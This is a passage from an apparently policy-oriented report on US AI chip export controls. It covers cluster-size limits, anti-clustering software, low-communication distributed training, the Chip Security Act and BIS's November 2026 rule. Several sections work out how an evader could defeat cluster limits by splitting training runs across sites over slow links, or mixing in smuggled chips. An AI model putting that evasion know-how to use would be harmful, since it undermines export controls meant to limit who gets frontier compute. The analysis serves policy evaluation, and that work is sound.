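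Current attestation isn't designed to prove which chips belong to the same cluster, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists this as an unsolved problem, especially when the cluster mixes different kinds of devices. A map built from authenticated links would also miss data that chips exchange indirectly through the servers' main processors.

A manufacturer can build a bandwidth cap into the chip, where it works without keys, a verifier or monitoring. But the cap applies to every customer, including those with permission to build a large cluster. A signed report could distinguish those customers from the rest and would not slow legitimate training runs. However, it would be useful only if BIS could act on a violation, for instance by refusing the next order, and a developer might finish a three-month training run before BIS did so.

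### What vendors offer today

Several existing products have some of the necessary functions. Fleet Intelligence measures NVLink traffic but doesn't restrict it. The H800 limited the speed of NVLink but not the number of chips in a cluster.

AMD's new racks can divide their chips into isolated groups called virtual pods, according to ServeTheHome, a technology news site. AMD designed the pods to stop a hardware fault in one group from affecting the others. For export control, someone other than the owner would have to set the groups and stop the owner from changing them. Locking part of a chip has a commercial precedent. Rohlf notes that Intel has sold products with hardware features it could enable remotely.

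Nvidia might have its own reasons to sell chips with such a limit. O'Gara and colleagues report that some customers have bought large numbers of its cheaper gaming GPUs and linked them for AI training, which breaches Nvidia's terms. A cluster limit could push those customers towards its more expensive data-centre chips.

Progress towards a secure version has been slow. Ansari judges that on-chip metering, which would supply the measurements for some of these limits, still needs research and development, and cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms had no working prototypes. Even so, under BIS's draft rule from March 2026, some buyers of fewer than 1,000 chips would have to use anti-clustering software to qualify for a licence exemption. Alper and Nellis's Reuters report on the draft does not name any software that would meet this requirement.

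## What a limit on cluster size prevents and what it misses

Even if anti-clustering software works and no owner can defeat it, its value depends on how much a developer can still do within the limit. The draft rule's threshold of 1,000 chips is one size to test. Alper and Nellis do not make clear whether all the chips at one site could work together. On the more generous reading, they could form a cluster of up to 1,000 but could not link to any others.

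### Three months on 1,000 chips

A current Blackwell chip can perform about 5 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second. If 1,000 of them run at 40% of that speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they complete:

1,000 × 5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 operations

A real training run offers a check on these assumptions. In August 2026 Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started training a model with 535 billion parameters. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a plan to train for about three months on 18 trillion tokens. A Chinese news report, *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (虎嗅网, 2026), puts the total at about 2.7 × 10^24 operations on 11 racks of 72 GPUs. The team counts on only 64 working GPUs per rack, or 704 in all (Wojdyla, 2026, *Expert parallelism at hero scale*). Over three months, each GPU therefore averages about 4.9 × 10^14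 useful operations per second.

Wojdyla reports that this is 21.5% of the hardware's peak, which implies a peak of 2.3 × 10^15, presumably for 16-bit arithmetic. Eight-bit arithmetic is twice as fast, so the chip figure of 5 × 10^15 is about right. The 40% looks optimistic, at least for a model like Marin's, which is a mixture of experts. This design uses only some of the parameters for each token (23 billion in this case), and the GPUs spend a lot of time sending tokens to the right experts.

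| Assumption | Useful operations per chip per second | 1,000 chips in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-bit, 40% of peak | 2 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Eight-bit, 30% of peak | 1.5 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Marin's actual rate | 4.9 × 10^14 | 3.8 × 10^24 |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A 1,000-chip site could exceed that threshold in three months if it trained efficiently with eight-bit arithmetic. It would need about eight months at Marin's rate.

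Training the newest models takes far more computation. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre could support a run of 3 × 10^27 operations, enough for a frontier model at the end of 2025. That is about 190 times the most optimistic figure for the 1,000-chip site, which would need more than 45 years to perform as many operations. Epoch AI also found that frontier training runs had recently been growing about fivefold a year, so the gap in late 2026 is probably wider. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes training at Meta on 100 times as many chips as the draft exemption would allow.

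So the limit would prevent a single site from training anything close to a frontier model, but the site could still train a capable one. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus, leading models in 2023 and 2024, took around 2 × 10^25 operations each to train.

### Counting chips or processing power

The November 2026 rule uses TPP instead of a number of chips, and sets the threshold for "significant" computing power provided to Chinese companies at 12,000,000. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The H200 has more memory but the same TPP. A current chip that performs 5,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second has a TPP of 40,000, so 300 of them reach the threshold. The rules use the bit length that gives the highest TPP, so it would take fewer chips to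 reach the threshold if they were especially fast at four-bit arithmetic.

Either group would complete about 4.7 × 10^24 eight-bit operations in 90 days at 40% of its peak. A site with 1,000 current chips has 40 million TPP, more than three times the threshold.

A limit on the number of chips allows more computation whenever vendors release a faster chip. A thousand H100s can complete about 6 × 10^24 eight-bit operations in 90 days, and the same number of Blackwell chips can complete 1.6 × 10^25. A TPP limit avoids this problem, but neither kind of limit accounts for better training methods. Hall reports that a mixture-of-experts design made Marin's training 3.6 times faster in practice than it was with the earlier recipe. If other developers make similar gains, a fixed amount of computation will produce a better model each year.

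### Joining sites over slow links

An owner with several permitted sites might try to train one model across all of them. Researchers at Google DeepMind published a method in 2023 that needs far less communication than ordinary training, in which chips update each other several times per second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. They called it DiLoCo, and it works in rounds:

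1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for many batches, without contacting the others.
3. Each site sends a hub the total change in its parameters.
4. The hub averages the changes, updates the shared model and sends it back.

Sites that exchange changes every 100 batches instead of after every batch send a hundredth as much data. Epoch AI reports that the original researchers could leave up to 500 batches between exchanges with only a small loss in quality. Sites can also round each number from 32 bits to four, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while training continues, so the chips spend less time waiting.

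These methods would largely defeat BIS's example limit of 1 GB/s. Under that limit, transfers would add more than six years to the ordinary training of a trillion-parameter model. If the sites instead exchanged changes to the parameters every 100 batches, at four bits per parameter, each site would send 0.5 TB a thousand times over 100,000 batches. Each transfer would take about eight minutes, and the thousand transfers would take less than six days in total.

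Chips at different sites also never need to connect to each other. In Google's newest version, the hub runs on ordinary processors. Firmware that checks the identity of connected chips would therefore find nothing wrong.

The largest run of this kind described in Epoch AI's review and later papers trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 groups at a time, each with at least eight B200s, trained it over the internet (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). The groups exchanged changes to the model through an online storage service. They sent only one in every 64 numbers, using two bits for its value and 12 for its position, which made the transfers about 146 times smaller than sending every number at 32 bits.

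Each group received at most 500 megabits per second and sent at most 110. BIS's example limit of 8,000 megabits per second is 16 times the higher of these speeds. The groups trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds communicating, so they were computing for 94.5% of the time. The figure was about 82% for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024.

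*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used the approach to train a 12-billion-parameter model across its own data centres in four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have allowed. In a simulation of eight data centres, the approach reduced the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84.

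None of these runs shows that the method works at the frontier. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 operations, which a single 1,000-chip site could complete in three to eleven days. Epoch AI expects bandwidth to be manageable for larger runs, but doubts that such projects will gather enough computing power to reach the frontier this decade. Its doubts mainly concern volunteers and small companies that pool their hardware. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large companies could use the same methods to connect their own data centres. A company with chips at many permitted sites would not need to recruit others to contribute hardware.

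### What splitting a run still costs

Training across sites wastes some of the computation because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges. Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training computation. If the loss kept growing at the same rate, ten sites of 1,000 chips each could perform 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, but the resulting model would be only as good as one trained with 1.0 × 10^26 operations in a single cluster. Training a model equivalent to one that used 3 × 10^27 operations in a single cluster would take about 190,000 chips in one cluster, or 690,000 spread over 690 sites, in the same 90 days. These figures extrapolate far beyond the eight-site result, but they suggest that a limit could more than triple the number of chips an evader needs for a run that large.

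Google's newer results are more encouraging for anyone trying to split a training run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that models of up to 9 billion parameters trained across eight separate groups of chips performed as well as conventionally trained ones. The average benchmark scores in Google's published comparison were 64.1% and 64.4%. But benchmark averages can hide small losses, and the models were much smaller than frontier ones. A central limitation of the method, according to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), is still that quality falls when changes are combined less often.

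Covenant-72B's scores don't show how much performance it lost by training over slow links. The model got 67.1% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had almost twice as much training data. It did worse on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, a test of common sense. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and differences in the data and training methods could hide that loss.

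Memory is a stricter constraint if the limit is small. In the usual form of DiLoCo, every group must hold a complete copy of the model and the numbers needed to train it, which together take roughly 16 bytes per parameter. Wojdyla gives a B200's usable memory as 185 GiB, or about 199 GB.

| Chips allowed in a group | Largest model it can train | Largest finished model it can run | Operations in 90 days |
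|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 billion parameters | 1.6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| 256 | 3.2 trillion | 51 trillion | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| 1,000 | 12 trillion | 199 trillion | 1.6 × 10^25 |

These figures don't account for working data, so the real maximums are lower. The last two columns assume one byte per parameter for a finished model and eight-bit training at 40% of peak speed.

A limit of eight chips would seriously restrict the size of model that separate groups could train together. Covenant-72B was close to the maximum size, and its developers had to keep moving some of the data in and out of the GPUs' memory. An evader could split the model itself between groups, as the company Pluralis has done over the internet, but the largest models Pluralis has trained this way have only about 8 billion parameters. A limit of 1,000 chips would leave enough memory for almost any current model, so it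 would mainly slow training.

The engineering is also harder. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training a very small model, with 22,000 parameters, over 1,000 km of optical fibre. The model needed only five bits per number and could miss 2% of the exchanges with little harm, so occasional interruptions would not stop an evader. But with four bits per number, rounding errors accumulated, and the model's error rose from 1.8% above normal after 40 rounds to 86% above normal after 640. The problem disappeared once the hub applied the same rounded update as the sites. These percentages may not apply to large models, but a developer could lose months to such a mistake.

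Decoupled DiLoCo also lets groups of chips use different generations of hardware, run at different speeds, and join or leave during training. In one experiment, adding temporary groups quadrupled the number of chips for part of the run and cut training time by 38%. An evader could therefore combine new chips at permitted sites with smuggled H100s, or use a cloud company's spare chips overnight.

### Running finished models

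A single server can run even a very large trained model. A server with eight B200s has about 1.6 TB of memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter and leave about 600 GB for users' requests. A 1,000-chip site could run 125 separate copies without the servers needing to exchange any data.

A site like this with a thousand current chips could run more than 200,000 AI agents at once, each producing 50 tokens per second. This estimate assumes a model that uses 23 billion parameters for each token, like Marin's, and so needs about 4.6 × 10^10 operations per token. It also assumes that the chips run at a tenth of their peak speed, since chips usually run well below peak when they generate text because they spend much of their time reading from memory. At that speed, each chip would produce about 11,000 tokens per second.

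A cluster limit would do little to stop a buyer who obtained chips through a front company to run hacking agents or analyse surveillance records. The buyer could download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and would not need to train anything. A limit of eight chips might raise the buyer's costs, because operators often spread a large model over dozens of chips to serve more users per chip, but it would not prevent these uses.

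### Reinforcement learning

Developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning after the initial training. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and a training step makes attempts like the better ones more likely. Different servers can generate the attempts independently, so this part resembles running a finished model.

INTELLECT-2 is the largest decentralised example in Epoch AI's review. Prime Intellect started with QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and used more than 800 machines to generate attempts. Generating attempts used four times as much computing power as training the model, so about four-fifths of the work could take place in small, separate groups of machines.

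The machines that generate attempts don't need the latest version of the model. Epoch AI notes that they often use one that is two to five training steps old, which leaves time for slow transfers. Sending a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter takes about 17 minutes at 1 GB/s. The attempts are mostly text and take very little bandwidth to send back, so a limit on the data leaving a group would barely affect the groups that generate them.

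The training step still needs a cluster, but it can be a small one. 81 B200s have enough memory for a trillion-parameter model, which is well within a limit of 256 or 1,000 chips, though a small cluster would take longer over each step. An unrestricted developer would have an advantage because it could update the model faster and waste less work on old versions. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

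### Effects on legitimate users

A foreign university with the same equipment as Marin would have 792 chips in 11 racks. Three more racks would bring it to 1,008 chips, just over the draft rule's limit. Until the university got permission to expand, it might have to run the new racks separately from the old ones, even though a three-month run like Marin's uses only about a quarter of the computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk. At Marin's standard of 64 working chips per rack, the university could rely on only 896 of the 1,008, so the rule would need to specify whether spare and broken chips count.

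Cloud companies move chips between customers all the time. If a provider's chips came in fixed sets of 256, a customer that wanted 300 would have to split its work between two sets joined by a slow link. The provider might also have trouble finding a use for the other 212 chips in those sets.

The TPP threshold creates a similar problem. Four racks of 72 current chips each have about 11,500,000 TPP, and a fifth takes the total over the threshold of 12,000,000. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the chips that serve companies with Chinese headquarters from the rest, because the rule adds up the computing power of data centres that work as a unified whole. An operator can also come to need a licence by reassigning a rack to another customer, without moving it.

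Companies often have ordinary commercial reasons to join distant sites, so an inspector who saw two sites exchange model updates could not assume that their owner was evading a limit. The network supplier DriveNets' *Scale-across AI* describes how WhiteFiber, a cloud provider, connected two data centres 83 km apart to form one cluster. Shilov's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data* (2026) reports that companies including Google and Cisco are working on networks that connect data centres across regions, because one site often can't supply enough power and cooling. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites.

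The limit could hinder a hospital group with far fewer chips. Two merging hospitals, for example, might each have a fixed set of 32 chips and want to train a diagnostic model on both sets of patient records. Their 64 chips couldn't all exchange data at full speed, because neither set's list includes the other's chips. The hospitals could instead keep the records where they are, train a copy of the model at each site and exchange only the changes to the model. DiLoCo grew out of federated learning, a technique for training models when privacy or slow connections prevent organisations from pooling their data. If regulators blocked low-communication training to stop evaders, the hospitals would also lose this option.

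## The rules and bills that would require these tools

In early December 2026, no general US export rule appeared to require location verification or anti-clustering software. A draft regulation from March offered small buyers an exemption from licensing if they used anti-clustering software. The Chip Security Act, then before Congress, would require checks on whether exported chips have reached China. BIS's November rule is in force, but it works through licences.

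| Instrument | Who would have to act | What they would have to do | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft rule, March 2026 | Exporters and foreign buyers | Get a licence or, at small sites, accept monitoring and anti-clustering software | Apparently never issued |
| Chip Security Act | The Commerce Department, then companies that design, sell or hold AI chips | Check that exported chips haven't gone to China or another forbidden country | Reportedly in the defence bill, awaiting votes |
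| BIS rule, November 2026 | Sellers of AI chips and data-centre operators | Get licences for certain countries and customers | In force since 19 November |
| Representative Foster's planned bill | Operators of advanced GPUs | Get a licence to run them | Planned for 2027 |

### The draft rule of March 2026

On 5 March 2026, Alper and Nellis reported that US officials were debating a rule under which even a foreign site with fewer than 1,000 AI chips could need a licence. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) said the draft covered virtually all AI chip exports worldwide. The draft would have changed nothing for countries such as Russia, which already can't buy the chips. Its conditions became stricter as the number of chips grew.

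| Number of chips | Condition in the draft |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | No licence needed if the exporter monitors the chips and the recipient uses anti-clustering software |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits from US export control officials as well |
| 200,000 or more | Possibly security guarantees, or investment in US AI data centres by the buyer's country |

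Under the draft, only the smallest buyers would have had to use anti-clustering software, and those that refused it could still have applied for a licence. At the average price of Megaspeed's chips, 1,000 chips cost about $34 million and 200,000 cost $6.8 billion. US officials can negotiate with a government over a $6.8 billion purchase and send inspectors to the site. They couldn't do that for every foreign company or university that wants a few hundred chips. That is probably why the draft relied on monitoring and software for those buyers.

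The exemption would also have let a front company receive up to 999 chips without BIS reviewing the order, as long as the company promised to use the software. Those chips would be worth about two and a half times as much as the 50 smuggled shipments C4ADS traced combined. BIS would then have depended on the exporter to notice if the chips disappeared.

Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at the Institute for Progress, told Alper and Nellis that the rule could help the government tackle chip diversion to China. But he called the licence requirements "overly broad" because they applied to the whole world, and suspected the Trump administration wanted bargaining power over its allies. The Biden administration had planned to exempt close allies from most restrictions. The Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing new rules and said it would follow the pattern of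 its deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had both agreed to invest in the United States.

Bloomberg warned at the time that officials might change the draft substantially or shelve it. BIS does not appear to have issued it. The rule BIS published in November added a licence requirement for five named countries, not nearly every country, so a company in Japan or Germany doesn't need anti-clustering software to avoid applying for a licence. Officials may have abandoned the March draft, or they may still return to it.

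### The Chip Security Act in 2025

Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the US House of Representatives in May 2025. Its original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every AI chip covered by the export rules. Each chip would need this function before export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country.

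Licence holders would also have had to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, that someone other than the approved user had it, or that anyone had tampered with it. The department could have kept a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and required licence holders to supply the information. This would have given BIS the legal power to build a registry like the one Avellar and Grunewald later proposed.

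The May 2025 text also required the department to study tools beyond location verification within a year, including ways to verify what a chip is being used for and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The department then had two years to require any tools it judged appropriate. These could have included a limit on linking chips, and no later version of the Act came as close to authorising one.

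The July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee removed both of those items from the study and doubled the deadline for the first requirement to a year. It also replaced a phrase that had required companies to change the chip itself. The May text required a chip to be "outfitted with" a security mechanism, while the July draft required it to be "secured by" one, which could be an inspector's visit.

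The July draft listed four acceptable kinds of mechanism:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular certifications by an American-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that it can account for all its chips and keeps them under secure control
- timed checks through a trusted landmark server
- any other method that the Commerce Department finds can verify a chip's location with significant confidence

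The draft also stated that the Act did not direct the department to require a kill switch, geofencing (a function that disables a chip outside a permitted area) or location verification built into hardware. The administration was still considering more intrusive options three weeks later, when a senior official quoted in Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) mentioned discussions about "software or physical changes" to improve location tracking.

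### The committee version and its critics

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. It kept the one-year deadline but no longer required companies to verify a chip's location. They would instead have to verify whether it had been illegally diverted to "destinations of concern", and only "to the maximum extent practicable". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises this version for deadlines that are too long and for allowing "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random. Rehman has no legal training, and the word "periodic" would not stop the Commerce Department from ordering surprise visits. But the concern about announced visits is reasonable, because prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the smugglers set up replica servers in expectation of inspectors.

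Certifications have a similar weakness. A cloud company that controls its own data centres can probably account for its chips better than any outsider, but being based in America doesn't guarantee that it will be honest. Supermicro would be an example if the charges against its co-founder are true. The Commerce Department would have to examine how a company controls its chips before accepting its certification.

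### The June 2026 amendment

In June 2026, Huizenga proposed adding the Act to the annual defence bill. The text is in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Before requiring anything of companies, the Commerce Department would have to assess which mechanisms work, what they cost and which ones it recommends. The assessment would begin on the day the bill became law. If the president signed it on 31 December 2026, the schedule would be:

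| Step | Limit after enactment | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the assessment | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule and first requirements | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
| First assessment of improved mechanisms | 2 years | 31 December 2028 |
| Requirement to use any improved mechanisms | 2 years after that assessment | 31 December 2030 |

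If the department published its proposal on the last permitted date, it would have only 95 days to collect and consider comments from chip companies, security experts and foreign customers before the final rule was due. It could publish the proposal earlier, but the assessment takes up most of the year.

The first requirements could use only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. This wording, which has been in the bill since May 2025, favours audits, certifications and software that companies already have. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a firmware update for delay-based location verification would take about a year, so a chip company could argue that the update was not feasible at enactment. The department could reply that engineers had already demonstrated the underlying technique on an H100.

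The amendment kept the committee's test of illegal diversion, which replaced the location requirement in the 2025 texts. It defines a "destination of concern" as a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or another country that the Commerce Department adds. Delay-based methods can meet this test much more easily than they can confirm an exact location. A 4 ms reply to a landmark in Singapore would be enough, because it rules out China. The same reply could come from a chip moved to Malaysia without a licence, but the amendment wouldn't require the check to detect that move unless the department added Malaysia.

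| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirements | Within 180 days | Within a year | Within a year, based on the assessment |
| What a check must verify | Location | Location | No illegal diversion to a destination of concern |
| Can an audit replace a technical check? | Not explicitly | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting suspected diversion | Mandatory | Mandatory | At the department's discretion |
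| Improved mechanisms | Mandatory if found appropriate | Mandatory if found appropriate | At the department's discretion |
| Waiver | None | Yes, after other measures fail | Yes, under stricter notice rules |

If the department included a reporting duty in its final rule, companies might have to report more often than under the May 2025 bill. That bill required a report only when a licence holder had credible information that something was wrong. Under the June version, the department could require a report whenever a mechanism still failed, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. A server that did not respond for too long could therefore trigger a report even if nobody suspected smuggling.

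The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it could accept certifications from an American cloud company in Malaysia while requiring a local reseller's customers to run timed checks. It would also have to explain how the rule applies in countries whose privacy laws restrict sending data abroad.

The amendment calls the companies' certifications "attestations". These are statements by a business about its inventory, unlike the signed reports that chips produce. The department could also accept attestations from other organisations it considers reliable.

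The waiver addresses the worry that foreign buyers might choose untracked chips from other countries over tracked American ones. The July 2025 draft allowed a waiver only if the department had first extended US controls to foreign-made chips and this had not solved the problem, and it required seven days' notice to Congress. Under the June amendment, the department would have to find that the checks placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing export powers had not dealt with the foreign competition. It would also have to send Congress a quantitative analysis at least 30 days before granting the waiver.

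### Chips and tools outside the Act

The June amendment covers AI chips and servers for data centres, but not gaming GPUs, ordinary processors or network switches. Customers have linked gaming GPUs to train AI models, so buyers could still build some clusters from hardware the Act doesn't cover. The requirements also wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States, or to companies that manufacture chips designed by someone else.

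The main requirement applies to chips when someone exports, re-exports or transfers them. A chip already in a Malaysian data centre would apparently not need a new mechanism while it stayed there with the same owner and use. The department could still verify its location and add it to the record, because those powers extend to chips already exported.

No version of the Act mentions anti-clustering software. The June amendment does not direct the department to require mechanisms that might "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, as anti-clustering software would, but this clause doesn't ban them. The same part of the amendment preserves the department's other enforcement powers, so BIS might still be able to require anti-clustering software under existing export law, for example as a licence condition. It could also offer looser controls to buyers who accept the software, as the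 March draft did.

The amendment gives companies some incentive to go further voluntarily. The department's reports to Congress would have to include any recommendations for relaxing export controls on chips that have security mechanisms. A vendor that developed a reliable way to limit clusters could use those reports to argue for easier sales abroad.

### The defence bill

The National Defense Authorization Act sets US military policy each year, and members of Congress often attach unrelated measures to it because it nearly always passes. By July 2026, supporters were trying to add three measures on chips, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). These were the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips; and the MATCH Act, which would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking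 equipment to China.

The House passed its version of the defence bill by only 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the Democrats were objecting to the war in Iran. The close vote is therefore weak evidence about support for chip tracking.

The chip measures gained momentum in November after reports that Huang had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang told Congress he had not shared sensitive information. Lawmakers and advocates interviewed for Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) thought the news made legislation more likely. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed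 the measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to include them.

The negotiated text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026) came out on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The Swedish news site Techkoll identifies these requirements as the Chip Security Act in *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

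The June deadlines and exemptions may have changed during the negotiations. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill's version of the MATCH Act was softer than the original. He also said the legislation would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. That would put into law a restriction BIS had introduced by regulation in November.

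On 9 December, the defence bill containing the Chip Security Act was due before the House Rules Committee, the last step before a vote of the full House. Both chambers still had to approve the bill and the president had to sign it before the act could become law. The bill's chances looked good, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

### The BIS rule of November 2026

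The November rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, and BIS is collecting comments until 19 January 2027. BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to BIS (2026). The rule has two main parts that affect AI chips abroad.

The rule's country-based provision requires a licence for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which BIS chose because of the risk of diversion. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if they meet the rule's conditions, but the exporter must report the transaction. Shipments already in transit when the rule took effect could qualify for a 30-day grace period.

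The customer part applies worldwide. Morrison Foerster explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. US export rules often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, but this part of the rule doesn't, so a Taiwanese server maker that knows about such a use still needs a licence if it builds Nvidia GPUs into its own machines.

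The rule counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator can't stay below the threshold simply by dividing chips between buildings. Data centers are linked if their network connections let them pool computing power, share work and copy each other's data, so that they operate "as a unified whole". For example, a company might have one site in Johor and another in Singapore, each providing 7,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers, equivalent to about 440 H100s. The company could stay below the threshold by running the sites separately, but if it ran them as one system, their combined 14,000,000 TPP would exceed it.

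The definition is less clear for sites that train a model together but exchange updates only occasionally. Each site would hold a copy of the model, so the sites would replicate some data, but they might never shift work between them. BIS could treat the shared training run as proof that the sites work as a unified whole, but the operator could argue that they are independent. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on how BIS adds up computing power across sites.

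Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", but this wording does not specify what happens to the chips they already have. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements could be challenged.

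The rule does not appear to require any technical tool. BIS's announcement mentions none, and the main changes Morrison Foerster list concern licences, due diligence by chip manufacturers and the withdrawal of most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. But BIS can attach conditions to the licences it grants, so it could ask a Malaysian buyer to accept location checks without waiting for Congress. The Chip Security Act would make some form of verification a general requirement, so exporters wouldn't have to negotiate it licence by licence.

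The November rule also covers renting chips remotely, which the Act's main requirement would miss because the chips don't move. To comply, the operator has to find out who owns its customers. BIS could use chip records to estimate how much computing power a site has, but it would need the operator's contracts to know how much of it serves Chinese companies.

### Whether companies could comply

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Act, says Nvidia was more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a November interview with MIT Technology Review in which Foster recalled discussing the technical details with Nvidia's representatives. He said their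 reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this".

This is one politician's account of a private conversation, and he supports the bill. Foster said Nvidia never put the statement in writing, and the company did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account. He has relevant expertise from designing computer chips during his earlier career as a particle physicist. In 2025, he told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

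Two and a half weeks after the interview, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its own location service. This is stronger evidence than the interview, because Nvidia can hardly call all location checks infeasible if it plans to impose them on its customers.

Still, the SIA and Foster may have been talking about different things. Nvidia can check its newest chips for cooperative customers, but other chip companies might not be able to do the same for every product and buyer within a year. Even Nvidia's service can't yet use attestation on Hopper GPUs, and its competitors may have less existing technology to build on. Whether companies could comply in time also depends on which methods the law allows. They could meet an audit or certification requirement without new technology, but if the Commerce Department insisted on a timed reply signed by the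 GPU, the owners of many existing chips would first have to install new firmware.

The objection that these tools are untested is harder to dismiss. Engineers have shown that an H100 can take part in a timed check, but nobody has published a large trial in which owners tried to cheat. Under the June 2026 amendment, the Commerce Department could run such a trial as part of its assessment, before it chose the first requirements, but it would have only 210 days to run the trial and report the results.

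### Foster's plan to license the use of GPUs

Foster told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce stricter legislation in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Unlike an export licence, which governs a sale or transfer, a licence to operate could bind whoever held the chip, even after several resales.

His 2025 plan, as he described it to Reuters, suggests how this might work. It would have directed regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for stopping them from booting without a proper licence under the export controls. A smuggler could still have taken a chip to China but would have needed a valid licence to use it. This resembles the offline licensing that Kulp and colleagues proposed and would need the same secure firmware and protected keys. Chips already in use might need an update before they could enforce such a licence, and smugglers would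 have a strong reason to refuse to install it.

Requiring chips to have permission before they start would go well beyond the Chip Security Act. Foster would need Congress to accept a control close to a kill switch, which the Act's sponsors were careful not to mandate.

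## From a failed check to enforcement, and what it costs

A failed location check is only a lead. Someone has to find out what happened to the chip, and BIS or a court has to act on the findings. Neither the Chip Security Act nor BIS's November rule would make a chip stop working because it failed a check.

### One alert, step by step

Suppose a cloud company in Johor has bought a server with eight Blackwell GPUs from a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, and one Monday the server doesn't respond to a location check.

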